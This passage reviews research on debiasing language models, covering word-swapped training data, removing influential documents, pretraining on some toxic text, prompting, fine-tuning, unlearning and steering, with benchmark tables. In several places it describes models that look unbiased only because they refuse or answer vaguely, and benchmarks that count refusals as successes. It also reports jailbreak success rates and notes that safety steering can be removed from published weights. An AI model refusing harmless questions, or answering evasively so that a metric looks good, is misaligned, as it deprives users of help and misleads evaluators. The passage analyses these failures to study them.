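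Some swaps depend on grammar. "Him" and "his" both become "her", but "her" has to become "him" in "I saw her" and "his" in "I read her book". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) report in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* that the tool AugLy got this wrong, turning "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" into "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". (This is a different Qian from the one who tested penalties in 2019.)

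Names cause another problem, since swapping the title in "Queen Elizabeth" gives "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore don't swap a gendered word if it refers to someone the text names. Their pronoun-resolution data has labels that identify these words, but ordinary web text doesn't. The exception also leaves a lot of text unbalanced, because news and encyclopedia articles mention many people by name. That may be why the grammatical version of swapping removed much less of their language model's bias than the simple version.

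Swapping can fail to correct the data when a word pair is badly chosen. The list pairs "manager" with "manageress", so swapping turns "The manager said he was late" into "The manageress said she was late" and never adds an example of "manager" with "she". The list also pairs "governor" with "matron", which turns "The governor vetoed the bill" into "The matron vetoed the bill".

Other copies are grammatical but false. For example, "Women made up 5 percent of the chief executives" becomes "Men made up 5 percent of the chief executives", and if a model is trained on both sentences, its training data supports each equally.

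### Why the model can adapt to changed text

Suppose "nurse" occurs near "she" 90 times in a corpus and near "he" 10 times. Adding copies of these passages with the pronouns swapped adds 90 occurrences near "he" and 10 near "she", which makes 100 of each. The best prediction is now that the two pronouns are equally likely, and training adjusts the word vectors and all the later layers together to produce it. Editing the vectors after training leaves the later layers with the weights they learned for the old vectors.

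A classifier could recover most words' original bias from the vectors that Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained on swapped text, probably because words like "nurse" and "receptionist" still appear in similar contexts after swapping.

The biggest obstacle is the amount of computation that training requires. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, estimate that training a BERT-style model takes over 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). BERT is tiny by current standards, and Llama 3's training text was about 5,000 times as large as BERT's. They therefore experimented on a model that learns from 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered, and takes only about 30 GPU-hours to train.

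The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which enlarged the corpus by 59 percent. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. Swapping slowed the learning of some linguistic skills at first, but with longer training the model nearly caught up with the original, and its bias stayed clearly lower. The random duplicates caused the same drop in performance but reduced bias only a little, so the drop seems to come from the duplication and not from the swapped words. Results for GPT-2 support this, since its perplexity rose more after extra training on unswapped text than on swapped text.

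A large model may not behave like this. Trhlik and colleagues compared how several debiasing methods changed the bias and performance of BERT and of their small model, and reported a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. But they used canonical correlation, which weights the two scores to make the match as close as possible, so a high figure is easy to reach with so few methods.

### Languages with grammatical gender

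In Spanish, changing the gender of one noun can mean changing half the sentence. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("the German engineer is very skilled") has to become "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wrote a program that does this in four steps. It works out which words depend on which, changes the noun's gender, infers the new grammatical tags of the other words and then rewrites their endings. For the third step, it picks the most probable set of tags m, where

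P(m) ∝ Π φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product covers every pair of grammatically linked words. ψ is high when their tags agree, and φ is higher when a word is left as it was, so the program makes no more changes than agreement requires.

The program got about 90 percent of the other words right in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew when tested on sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without converted copies. They measured bias by the difference in log probability between the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". Adding the converted copies reduced bias by a factor of 2.5 on average, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

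The log probabilities for one Spanish phrase show why simple swapping is not enough:

| Training text | "El ingeniero bueno" | "La ingeniera buena" | "El ingeniera bueno" (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −27.6 | −31.3 | −32.2 |
| With simple swaps | −27.8 | −31.7 | −27.1 |
| With full conversion | −28.5 | −30.5 | −33.5 |

Simple swapping left the gap between the masculine and feminine phrases almost unchanged and made the ungrammatical phrase the most likely of the three. Full conversion roughly halved the gap.

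The program still makes mistakes. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may change "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it doesn't detect that both nouns describe the same person. It also can't distinguish "alemán" meaning a German man from "alemán" meaning the German language.

### Groups without neat word pairs

Swapping words in the training data is harder for race and age than for gender, because they have no equivalent of "he" and "she". "Black" and "white" are often just colours, and people of many backgrounds share the same names. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) avoids swapping words by training on StereoSet's ready-made anti-stereotypical sentences, but the correction then covers only the stereotypes in that dataset.

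To produce a more general solution, Qian and colleagues hired 524 crowdworkers to rewrite 98,583 passages, changing a person's gender, race or age. The researchers then trained a model to make the same kind of change, used it to alter RoBERTa's training text, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. The altered passages replaced the originals, so the amount of text stayed the same.

The table's first row gives the share of WEAT and SEAT tests that found a significant association. HolisticBias measures how often a model treats two descriptions of people, such as two ages, significantly differently in the same sentences. Lower scores are better for both, and a score of 50 is ideal for CrowS-Pairs.

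| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT and SEAT | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| GLUE tasks, average | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

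Gender bias fell on every test, and GLUE performance did not drop. The results for race and age were mixed. With 160 GB of text, the race score on CrowS-Pairs and the age score on HolisticBias both got worse.

Altering the much smaller fine-tuning datasets may achieve most of the benefit. Qian and colleagues counted how often a classifier's answer changed when their rewriting model changed the people in the question. The larger RoBERTa's answers changed 4.7 percent of the time. Altering only the pretraining text reduced this to 3.6 percent, while altering only the fine-tuning data, or both, reduced it to 3.2 percent. With 16 GB of text, however, doing both was clearly better than either step alone. This measure favors the method because the same rewriting model produced the training text and the test questions.

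The rewriting model also introduces historical errors. It changed a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a "King Victor" who never existed. Qian and colleagues accept such errors in research but advise against using the method for tasks like detecting misinformation. GLUE averages wouldn't show whether FairBERTa is less accurate about history than RoBERTa.

### Rewriting text with a language model

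Large language models can now do the rewriting without thousands of human examples. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gendered words in news commentary, then use Llama 3 8B to rephrase each sentence with more context. They discard the 30 percent of sentences that are most ambiguous to the model being debiased, and train that model further on the rest. The table shows the language-modelling (LM) and stereotype scores on StereoSet.

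| Treatment | BERT: LM score | Stereotype score | GPT-2: LM score | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.87 | 59.95 | 77.46 | 63.17 |
| Simple swapping | 68.41 | 58.55 | 69.61 | 57.34 |
| Swapping and rephrasing | 78.67 | 57.75 | 75.25 | 56.13 |

Rephrasing prevented most of the damage, and the stereotype scores were slightly better too. This suggests that much of the harm from swapping comes from training on poor text and isn't an unavoidable result of removing bias. But Parihar and colleagues don't report a comparison with sentences that Llama rephrased without swapping, so the recovery may be partly due to Llama's prose in general. They also warn about the amount of computation rewriting requires, which would be far greater for a whole pretraining corpus.

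Researchers have used similar methods on toxic text, meaning text that is offensive, hateful or biased. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) shows that a capable general-purpose model can rewrite it without help from specialised models. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, add a small model trained on hate speech. At each word, their method lowers the odds of the words that this small model likes much more than the main model does. It generates several versions and keeps the one with the highest value of

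λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ)(similarity to the original)

After Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten text, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The same classifier chose the rewrites and judged the model, so the result is less independent than it looks. They present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it on models already pretrained on ordinary text.

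### Deleting the documents that cause the bias

Rewriting a whole corpus would be unnecessary if a few documents caused most of the bias. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for finding such documents. The corpus was 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, far too many to measure each article's effect by removing it and retraining the vectors.

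GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of the tables for the individual articles. Subtracting one article's counts therefore gives the exact table for the corpus without it. Brunet and colleagues then estimated where each affected word vector w would end up, holding GloVe's other parameters fixed:

w′ ≈ w − H⁻¹ (gradient with the new counts − gradient with the old counts)

The gradient is the slope of the training loss at w, and H is the curvature of the loss at that point. Removing groups of articles and retraining changed the bias by amounts that closely matched the estimates (r² of at least 0.985).

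"Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings" measured bias with a WEAT that compares science and arts words with male and female ones. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, under 1 percent of the corpus, reduced the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. The score on an analogy test didn't change significantly. Removing 10,000 random articles made no significant difference to the bias in GloVe vectors. Many of the influential articles were unsurprising, such as obituaries of male astronomers and a list of scientists, almost all male, elected to the Academy of Sciences.

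Removing articles corrects less of the bias than WEAT scores suggest. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way, and WEAT gives that word the same weight as a common one. In GloVe vectors, removing 0.07 percent of the articles reversed the measured bias. Someone could therefore make a corpus pass the test while leaving most of its stereotypes in place. The deleted obituaries were presumably accurate, so the method also removes facts.

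### When cleaner data makes a model harder to correct

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that such filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Altering training text can also make models worse. Qian and colleagues cite a study by Sen and colleagues in which hate-speech detectors trained on counterfactual text more often mistook harmless mentions of social groups for hate speech.

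Li and colleagues tested whether including some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct afterwards. They reasoned that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so a concept that is rare in the training data may have to share a direction with unrelated ones. Suppressing that direction would then disturb the unrelated concepts too. With more examples, the concept would get a more distinct direction, which could be suppressed with less effect on the others.

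The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on the same set of about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, adding posts from the forum 4chan in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 25 percent. They then tried several corrections. Steering shifts the output of 30 of the model's attention heads away from toxicity as it generates text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model further to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on the model's responses to two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

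| Correction | Training text | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | Clean | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% 4chan | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
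| Strong steering | Clean | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| DPO | Clean | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% 4chan | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before any correction, but less toxic after both received the same correction. Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and the benefit shrank beyond that.

Steering at the same strength also raises the loss more in the 4chan model, so it is fairer to compare results at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is still much less toxic, scoring 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, against 19.82 at 2.88 for the clean model. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the same two settings give 14.28 and 13.33, so the advantage disappears. The DPO results are more convincing, because toxicity fell much further in the 4chan model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss.

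This supports Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' view that a system should keep its knowledge of prejudice and learn not to act on it. It also supports late edits, since steering changes a finished model's internal vectors. Similarly, Van der Wal and colleagues found that deleting gender directions from their recurrent model removed more bias after long training had concentrated gender in a few places. A developer who removed every sexist sentence from the training text might end up with a model that recognises sexism poorly and is hard to steer away from it.

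The 10 percent figure may not apply to other models or unwanted traits, because Li and colleagues studied only toxic language in a small model and left other traits to future work. Occupational stereotypes are also much more common in ordinary text than 4chan's style of abuse, so a model probably doesn't need extra examples to represent them well. Word swapping avoids part of the problem because it keeps the original sentences alongside the altered copies.

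Keeping toxic text in the training data also makes safety depend on the later correction. When Li and colleagues attacked the models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, strong steering cut the attacks' success rate from 82 to 38.5 percent for the 4chan model and from 80 to 46 percent for the clean one. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the steering on, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can turn the steering off, and the model is then more toxic than one trained on clean text.

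## Is it better to correct the finished model's behaviour?

Correcting a finished model's behaviour is often the only option, because few organisations can retrain a large language model and customers of a commercial model can't edit its vectors. The best recent methods bring some bias scores close to the ideal and lower accuracy by at most a few points. Others damage the model as badly as a careless edit to its embeddings, and some methods probably appear to succeed only because the model avoids answering.

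These methods are meant to change what a model writes or predicts, whereas debiasing an embedding is meant to change the positions of words. But the two approaches overlap. An instruction in the prompt changes no weights, but unlearning does, and steering edits the model's internal vectors much as INLP and LEACE do.

### How the methods work

Instructing the model takes fewer resources than any other correction. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested several instructions on chat models in *BIASFREEBENCH*. A short warning at the end of the user's question can name a type of bias to avoid, or the prompt can tell the model to reason step by step towards an unbiased answer. The model can also rewrite the question to remove any bias, then answer the new version in a fresh conversation. In self-correction, the model answers first, and a second prompt asks it to check that answer for bias and try again.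 Rewriting and self-correction take more computation because the model has to work through the task at least twice.

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of unbiased replies. After the sentence "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the model might learn to continue with a description of a young woman. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows the model a reply to avoid, such as one about an older white man. Its loss is

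loss = −log σ( β log(p′(good) / p(good)) − β log(p′(bad) / p(bad)) )

where p and p′ are a reply's probabilities before and after training, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the good reply gains on the bad one. It keeps falling after the two are equally likely, so DPO can replace one bias with its opposite.

A task vector works backwards. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to give biased replies, calculates how much each weight changed, and subtracts that change from the original:

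new weights = original − (biased copy − original)

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 in the biased copy, subtracting that change from the original weight gives 0.47 in the corrected model. But fine-tuning also changes weights for reasons unrelated to bias, such as the length and style of the example replies, and the subtraction applies those changes in reverse too.

Unlearning lowers the probability of stereotypical text directly. The crudest version trains the model to predict such text as badly as possible, which can wreck it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* uses a gentler loss, which simplifies to

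(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the stereotype's new probability divided by its old one. The push weakens as r shrinks. With β set to 1, a stereotype that has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability gets only 2 percent of the push it got at the start.

Steering changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. The simplest form subtracts the part of each vector that lies along a bias direction, as SentenceDebias does. Other forms add a vector or raise or lower the activations of particular neurons.

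### Scoring bias and accuracy together

A model can seem less biased by refusing to answer, so a useful test must also check accuracy. BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, does this by including both ambiguous and clear questions. In one ambiguous question, a person who jogs after work shares an office with a person who uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say who is productive. The right answer is "unknown" because the question doesn't give enough information, but Llama 3.1 8B chose the jogger. Clear questions include the information needed to answer, so "unknown" is marked wrong.

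For ambiguous questions, the usual bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotypical answers / answers that name a person − 1)

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 questions out of 100, names the stereotyped person in 15 and names the other person in 5. Its score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1), or 0.10. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 0 but would fail every question with a clear answer.

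Developers care about refusals for the same reason. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says the models handled prompts about bias and integrity much as earlier ones had, and very rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic reports mixed results for the later Mythos 5.1 on its standard safety evaluations, which include bias, but again found that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. These are broad summaries, so they don't show how much any particular correction achieved.

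### Instructions compared with training

Xu and colleagues used only BBQ's ambiguous questions. They gave the model the two people as options, left out "unknown", and told it to choose one. Their score is the percentage of replies that either decline to choose or go against the stereotype. They also used FairMT-Bench, in which a conversation runs for five turns and automated judges check the last reply for bias.

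The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and COPA, in which the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. Xu and colleagues ran these two tests only for the methods that change the model's weights.

| Method | BBQ, bias-free replies | FairMT-Bench, bias-free replies | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
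| None | 52.4% | 76.8% | | |
| Warning in the prompt | 52.6% | 89.2% | | |
| Self-correction | 82.7% | 83.0% | | |
| Rewriting the question | 95.5% | 78.8% | | |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8% | 94.4% | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 82.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 58.6% | 82.5% | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 80.6% | −22.6 | −34.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 88.7% | −2.0 | +3.0 |

(Safe RLHF trains the model against two other models, one that rewards helpfulness and one that penalises harm.)

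On average, prompting did better than training on both tests and on all six models that were tested with each method. Larger models benefited more from prompting. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model gives more weight to what is in its prompt than to what it learned in training, so an instruction can override a stereotype without anyone having to find and remove it.

The task vector beat DPO on BBQ in five of the six models, but on FairMT-Bench in only three. It also lowered BoolQ and COPA scores by between 11 and 34 points in the four models tested for accuracy. Llama's COPA score fell from 94 to 60, where guessing would give 50. The description of the training data is also contradictory, since the fine-tuned copy learns stereotypical replies in one passage and anti-stereotypical ones in another. A model this badly damaged might score well on bias only because its replies are too vague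 to count as stereotypes.

BBQ scores near 50 are hard to interpret in this experiment. A model that always picked one of the two people at random would score 50 without favouring the stereotype. Llama's original 52.4 percent may partly reflect forced guessing, and the jump to 95.5 percent after rewriting may mean the model stopped picking either person. Safe RLHF's poor result fits this reading, because Xu and colleagues saw fewer "unknown" replies and think its reward for helpfulness made models more decisive.

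Rewriting the question also helped much less in the long conversations in FairMT-Bench, where it raised Llama's score by only two points. Rewriting sometimes changed the question's meaning, and 3.8 percent of the replies no longer matched what the user had asked.

### Can a model correct itself?

Self-correction looks good in that comparison, but Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Debias* that it usually made models worse. (Their method is unrelated to the 2021 prompting method of the same name.) They used six fairness tests, a science test and a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. The table shows scores before and after the prompt to self-correct. Jigsaw is a fairness test that uses online comments.

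| Model | BBQ | Jigsaw | GSM8K | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 91.2 → 89.0 | 65.8 → 45.1 | 85.1 → 84.8 | 70.4 → 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.6 → 63.7 | 72.7 → 68.3 | 84.6 → 83.5 | 77.4 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.2 → 91.0 | 72.4 → 20.6 | 87.2 → 84.4 | 77.5 → 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 → 50.2 | 67.3 → 29.1 | 81.8 → 67.2 | 52.3 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to self-correct | 97.0 → 97.1 | 72.1 → 71.9 | 87.6 → 89.5 | 81.7 → 82.1 |

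Most of the loss came from the fairness tests. Scores for ordinary reasoning fell much less, except in Llama. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that self-correction raised Qwen3 8B's BBQ score from 50 to 91. The same model had already scored 95 in Feng and colleagues' test before any correction, so the two teams must have presented or scored the questions very differently. One likely difference is whether the model could choose "unknown".

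Refusals may explain much of the disagreement. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues made models start from biased reasoning and then tried several ways of prompting or filtering the answer. The models often refused to answer or produced incoherent rewrites. Xu and colleagues count a refusal as a success, but it is a failure on any question with a right answer.

The same experiment shows why step-by-step reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard. After a biased first step, such as a claim that chief executives need to be dominant, the models wrote something like "wait" or "but" in 12 to 33 percent of cases. Even then, they usually went on to justify the stereotype.

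Feng and colleagues train the model to recover from biased reasoning. They gave Qwen3 8B pairs of biased and corrected reasoning, and trained it both to answer well on the first try and to repair a bad answer. They then applied a form of preference training only to the reasoning after the biased step, leaving out the valid beginning. The training raised the average score by 4.2 points, and self-correction added just 0.4 more. The BBQ result is the least surprising, because 10,000 training examples came from BBQ.

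More detailed instructions can also help. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) borrowed five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype and then describes in detail a person who contradicts it. For the claim that women are too emotional to lead, the example is Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. One of the paper's co-authors, Aylin Caliskan, had argued in the 2016 WEAT draft that systems should keep their associations but control how they act on them.

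Raj and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuned models on 500 examples, or had the model revise its first answer by following a technique's three steps. On each of three models, revision with and without fine-tuning took the top two places in an average ranking over five bias tests, ahead of eleven earlier methods. Fine-tuning alone helped only a little. In the best case, average bias, measured as the distance from an unbiased model's score, was 2 percent, and accuracy on reasoning tests was 90 percent. Some other methods reached equally low bias but did much worse on reasoning, which the researchers think may be due to vague answers and refusals.

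The five techniques gave very similar results, so the psychology behind each may matter less than making the model follow a definite procedure. Training on gender also reduced other kinds of bias, by up to 14.8 percent. Raj and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the models now process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well. Their main tests used short questions and sentence comparisons, not long conversations.

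### Unlearning stereotypes without wrecking the model

Unlearning needs to be combined with other training objectives that preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. BiasUnlearn, the method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, combines the unlearning loss with ordinary training on anti-stereotypical sentences and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text. On GPT-2 Large, the StereoSet language-modelling (LM) score was 93.0 with the full method and 57.7 without the anti-stereotype training.

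BiasUnlearn also guards against overcorrection. When the stereotype score for one type of bias drops below 50, it swaps the sentences to forget with the sentences to keep and continues training. DPO had no such safeguard, and in a comparison on Llama 3 its stereotype score kept falling as training continued.

The next table compares BiasUnlearn with fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical sentences and with BiasEdit. BiasEdit trains small networks to find weight changes that make a stereotype and its opposite equally likely. Changes in LM score are in brackets.

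| Method | Mistral 7B: stereotype score | Llama 3 8B: stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Fine-tuning on anti-stereotypes | 47.6 (+1.7) | 55.2 (+4.3) |
| BiasEdit | 45.9 (−13.6) | 45.2 (−26.1) |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 (−1.4) | 51.7 (−0.4) |

These scores overstate BiasUnlearn's success, because its training sentences came from another part of StereoSet. The researchers also appear to have used the same development set to decide when to swap the sentences and to measure the result, in which case the scores are near 50 partly because the swaps were timed using that set. CrowS-Pairs is a fairer test, and the method did well there too. Llama 3's score fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion.

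The LM score is a weak check on quality, but conversation tests gave similar results. On MT-Bench, where another model scores the replies, the chat version of Llama 3 fell from 7.83 to 7.68 after correction, and that of Mistral from 6.60 to 6.49. The researchers also trained the correction on the base models as a small set of add-on weights, then attached it to the chat versions. This cut the Llama chat model's stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8, and its MT-Bench score was 7.71. A developer could therefore correct a base model once and reuse the correction on chat models built from it, at least for these two families.

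### Strengthening what a model knows about bias

Most methods try to suppress biased behaviour. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to strengthen the model's knowledge of what is biased. Its method, KnowBias, starts with as few as 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. The paper shares several authors with *Debias It Yourself*, so the two aren't independent.

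KnowBias then looks for the neurons that contribute most to the right answers. To measure each neuron's contribution, it raises the neuron's activity from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer along the way. While the model is in use, KnowBias multiplies the activity of the selected neurons by a constant. The weights don't change, and the developer can turn the correction off.

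The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The rank is a method's average position among eight methods across several bias tests, where 1 is best. The other columns give accuracy on science and common-sense questions. FairSteer is another steering method, and the prompting method has the model answer in two stages.

| Method | Bias rank | OpenBookQA | COPA | ARC Challenge | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
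| None | | 57.8% | 71.3% | 61.1% | 76.1% |
| FairSteer | 6.4 | 59.0% | 68.1% | 62.8% | 77.5% |
| Two-stage prompting | 4.0 | 48.0% | 55.5% | 51.6% | 64.9% |
| BiasEdit, aimed at gender | 4.2 | 39.8% | 62.8% | 42.9% | 54.6% |
| KnowBias | 2.3 | 54.9% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 73.7% |

Two-stage prompting lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points, while KnowBias, which edits the model's internal activity, lowered it by 2 to 4 and ranked better on bias. This is some of the strongest evidence against relying on prompts. FairSteer barely lowered accuracy, but it also did little about bias. KnowBias had the best average rank on all three models, and its largest loss on any accuracy test was 3.8 points.

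Ranks don't show the size of the improvement, however. On BBQ's ambiguous questions about gender, KnowBias moved Llama 3.2 3B's bias score from −0.0066 to −0.0018. That was the best result of the eight methods, but the model had shown almost no bias to begin with. On Llama 3.1 8B, KnowBias also made two CrowS-Pairs scores worse, raising the gender score from 56.8 to 58.0 and the religion score from 57.3 to 62.1.

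An example that Pan and colleagues present as a success shows a deeper problem with stereotype scores. Given a sentence about an Eritrean man, the original model gave a probability of 84 percent to him taking food to a homeless shelter and 11 percent to him looking for a car to steal. After correction with KnowBias, both probabilities were 50 percent, which made the criminal continuation more than four times as likely as before. Few users would call this progress, but it counts as progress if an unbiased model is defined as one that prefers the stereotype half the time.

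Scores like these are also far removed from decisions about real people. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) works on a model's internals too, but aims at more realistic uses.

### Side effects on other biases and on knowledge

A correction aimed at one group can affect how a model treats others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested for this in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, using prompts, BiasEdit and two versions of steering, one at a single layer and one at the last five. In 160 experiments, they applied each method to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion or profession bias, and measured all four kinds on StereoSet.

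They judged the overall effect by icat, a combined score that rewards a high LM score and a stereotype score near 50. It improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6 percent of cases, but got significantly worse on other kinds of bias in 31.5 percent. Methods aimed at profession bias worsened the profession score by 3.2 points on average.

These figures don't establish Chand and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing significantly worsened the models in most runs. The two percentages also measure different things. To judge whether side effects are mostly harmful, a reader would need to know how often the untargeted scores improved. Religion had the largest side effects in both directions, but it has only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

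The methods were not very effective. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 percent of its runs, prompts in 45 percent, and the two kinds of steering in 42.5 and 35 percent. An edit that changed the score at random would lower it about half the time.

Other versions of these methods may well work better. Chand and colleagues found each bias direction in the model's final layer but removed it from earlier layers, where the same information may lie along a different direction. Seven of the ten models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions as chat models are, so the prompts were unlikely to work on them. The experiment shows that a correction can affect other groups too, but it is weak evidence that most corrections do.

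Debiasing may also reduce a model's general knowledge. In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) debiased GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B using further training on word-swapped text, further training with dropout, and instructions. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Scores fell in 76 percent of the comparisons for GPT-2, 67 percent for Phi-2 and 57 percent for Llama 2.

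The size of the losses is more informative. In the seven non-mathematical subjects, Llama 2 never lost more than 3.2 points. Phi-2's largest loss was 5.1 points, when training on gender-swapped text lowered its psychology score from 44.0 to 38.9 percent. GPT-2's results mean very little because it scored around 10 percent before debiasing, about what guessing would achieve on questions with ten options.

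Korkmaz and colleagues also had the models summarise Reddit posts. Training on gender-swapped text cut the toxicity of GPT-2's summaries from 0.048 to 0.007, but their faithfulness to the original post fell by about half, from 0.118 to 0.061. Contrastive learning, the proposed alternative, trains a model to tell good summaries from toxic or inaccurate ones. With it, Llama 2's toxicity fell from 0.083 to 0.068 and its faithfulness rose from 0.040 to 0.325. Korkmaz and colleagues credit the method with avoiding the usual trade-off. But the original model's faithfulness of 0.040 suggests that it could hardly do the task, and much of the gain may therefore come from learning to summarise.

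The most troubling side effect appeared in an earlier study of toxic language, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), which measured how well models predicted harmless tweets before and after several kinds of detoxification. One method, PPLM, uses a classifier to steer the model's internal activity as it generates text. It raised perplexity 2.1-fold on tweets in what the study calls White-aligned English, and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose disproportionately on tweets in African-American English. The gap widened as detoxification got stronger, and at the extreme, perplexity on African-American English was over 400 times as high as on White-aligned English.

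The likely cause is that toxic text often mentions these groups, so training or steering a model away from toxicity also moves it away from text about them. Anthropic's low refusal rates on sensitive topics suggest that current models can avoid the most obvious form of this problem, but a model that rarely refuses requests may still understand a dialect poorly.

Average perplexity would show almost none of this harm. If 5 percent of a test set mentioned minorities, overall perplexity would rise about 2.2-fold under PPLM instead of 2.1-fold.
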